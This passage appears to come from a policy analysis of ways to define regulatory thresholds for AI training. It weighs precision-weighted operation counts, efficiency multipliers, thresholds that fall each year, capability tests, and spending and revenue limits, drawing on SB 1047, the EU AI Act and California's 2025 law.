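**Precision weighting.** Regulators could weight each training operation by its number of bits, as TPP does. They would need a record of how many operations a developer ran in each format and a rule for mixed cases, such as the FP4 by FP8 multiplications in DeepSeek-V4's post-training. However, the bit count is a fair guide to how fast a chip can work in each format but a poor guide to how much a model learns from each operation. With FP16 as the reference, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in FP8 would count as 7.5 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold, even though the model would be nearly as good as one trained in FP16. DeepSeek's loss gap of up to 0.25 percent suggests weighting FP8 at 0.8 to 0.95 instead of 0.5, and Agrusa and colleagues' result suggests weighting FP4 at about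 0.85 instead of 0.25.

A regulator could adjust for efficiency by multiplying each developer's operations by its compute multiplier. To measure the multiplier, the regulator would need a reference recipe, a fixed set of test text, well-tuned runs of the old and new methods at several scales, and access to methods that companies keep secret. Published multipliers for the Muon optimizer alone range from about 1.1× to 2×, so a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations could count as 6.6 × 10²⁴ or 1.2 × 10²⁵, depending on which study the regulator used.

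A simpler rule would lower the threshold for everyone each year by an estimate of average progress. This requires only one number, but estimates range from 1.6× to 10× or more, and the rule would soon cover very small projects. After three years at 3× a year, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's reported cost per operation, a final training run of that size costs about $600,000. Hooker instead suggests a threshold that moves with the models released each year, for example one that covers only those above a certain percentile. Regulators would then need reports from many developers, including those far below the limit.

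Regulators could base the rules on what a model can do instead of how much computation went into training it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts computation as an imperfect measure for now and asks for a capability-based alternative. It also gives the main objection, that benchmarks saturate and change quickly and nobody has standardized how to run them. Regulators would need secure tests for each kind of risk and a way to make sure that developers had tried hard to bring out a model's best performance. They would also need to repeat the tests after release because, as Davidson and colleagues found, tools and better prompts can raise a model's abilities without retraining.

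Regulators can set thresholds on spending, which is easier to audit than training methods and automatically reflects lower precision and higher utilization. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lets the Commission consider the estimated cost and time of training when it designates a model.

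Regulators would need to decide which costs to include and how to price an hour of chip time. A run of 40 million chip-hours costs $80 million at $2 an hour and $160 million at $4, and the bill's limit lies between the two. The spending needed to reach a given capability also falls as methods improve and chips get cheaper.

California's 2025 law reserves its strictest duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to verify and doesn't depend on precision or training efficiency. But a small company with a very efficient training method would escape these duties, however capable its model.
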